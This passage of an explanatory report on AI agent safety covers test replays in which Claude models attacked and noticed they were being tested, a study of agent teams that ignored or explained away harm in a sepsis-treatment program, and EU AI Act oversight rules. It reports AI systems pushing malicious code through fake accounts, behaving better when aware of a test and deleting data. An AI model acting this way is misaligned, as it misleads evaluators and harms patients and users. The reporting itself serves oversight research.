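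Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness of the test explains it, the models might behave worse in ordinary use. AISI has since worked on isolating and monitoring its test systems and no longer gives agents internet access by default in such tests, which protects outsiders whichever explanation is right.

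### Mutual review and a safety lead

Companies also run agents in teams, where one agent can check another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes the result safer. In its main example, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

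The researchers had made these goals incompatible, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Treating even 27 patients would bring the average cost to $1,445, while an average of $1,000 would pay for only 14 treatments, half the number needed.

A single agent usually protected more patients than a team running on the same model. Each team had eight coders and a manager that divided the work. With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

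Mutual review did not reliably bring the teams back to the single agent's level, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for dangers in the system as a whole. In the teams that used it, a dedicated reviewer, another coder or the manager had to approve every piece of work, and the coder had to revise it until the reviewer agreed.

Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program and gave it the authority to change any file. For some teams, the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. The table shows estimated gains over an ordinary team across five Claude models.

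| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share of the gain linked to testing, finding and fixing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (may be due to chance) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The last column supports the researchers' explanation, *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The riders who passed the fallen man on the escalator near Boston may have done the same. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the whole program. When they found harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. The document worked differently, apparently by making each coder more cautious about its own part.

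The problem came partly from a habit that is usually sensible, staying within one's assignment. An agent that does this is less likely to delete someone's database, but if all eight coders do it, nobody checks the combined result. The safety lead had permission to go beyond its own part, but the reviewers could only ask for changes to one piece of work and could not repair the whole.

The safety lead alone gave uneven results on two of the five models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the lead and the document together were again the most reliable arrangement, but the Claude Opus 4.6 team still scored 8 points below a single agent. An AI model labelled the agents' behaviour from their transcripts, so the explanation is less certain than the scores. The study also uses the single agent's choice, which costs more money, as its standard.

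### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require some of these remedies for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to detect faults and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting of use.

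A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Kiro's inherited access would not satisfy this rule because an agent does not count as a person.

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first group is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. The second is systems that are products covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or safety components of such products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but a general coding agent like Replit's or Gemini CLI normally would not.

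The rules do not apply yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For the product group, the date moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. Delays in technical standards and guidance contributed to the postponement.

When it applies, Article 14 will deal most directly with the second problem in the taxonomy, a stop that doesn't restore control. A stop button can't prevent a nine-second deletion, so a developer of a fast-acting agent may need approval steps or narrower permissions for effective oversight. An employer can reverse a mistaken rejection of a job applicant if the post is still open, but restoring deleted records requires a copy, which Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to keep. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness,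 mentions backup plans only as one possible way to make a system more resilient.
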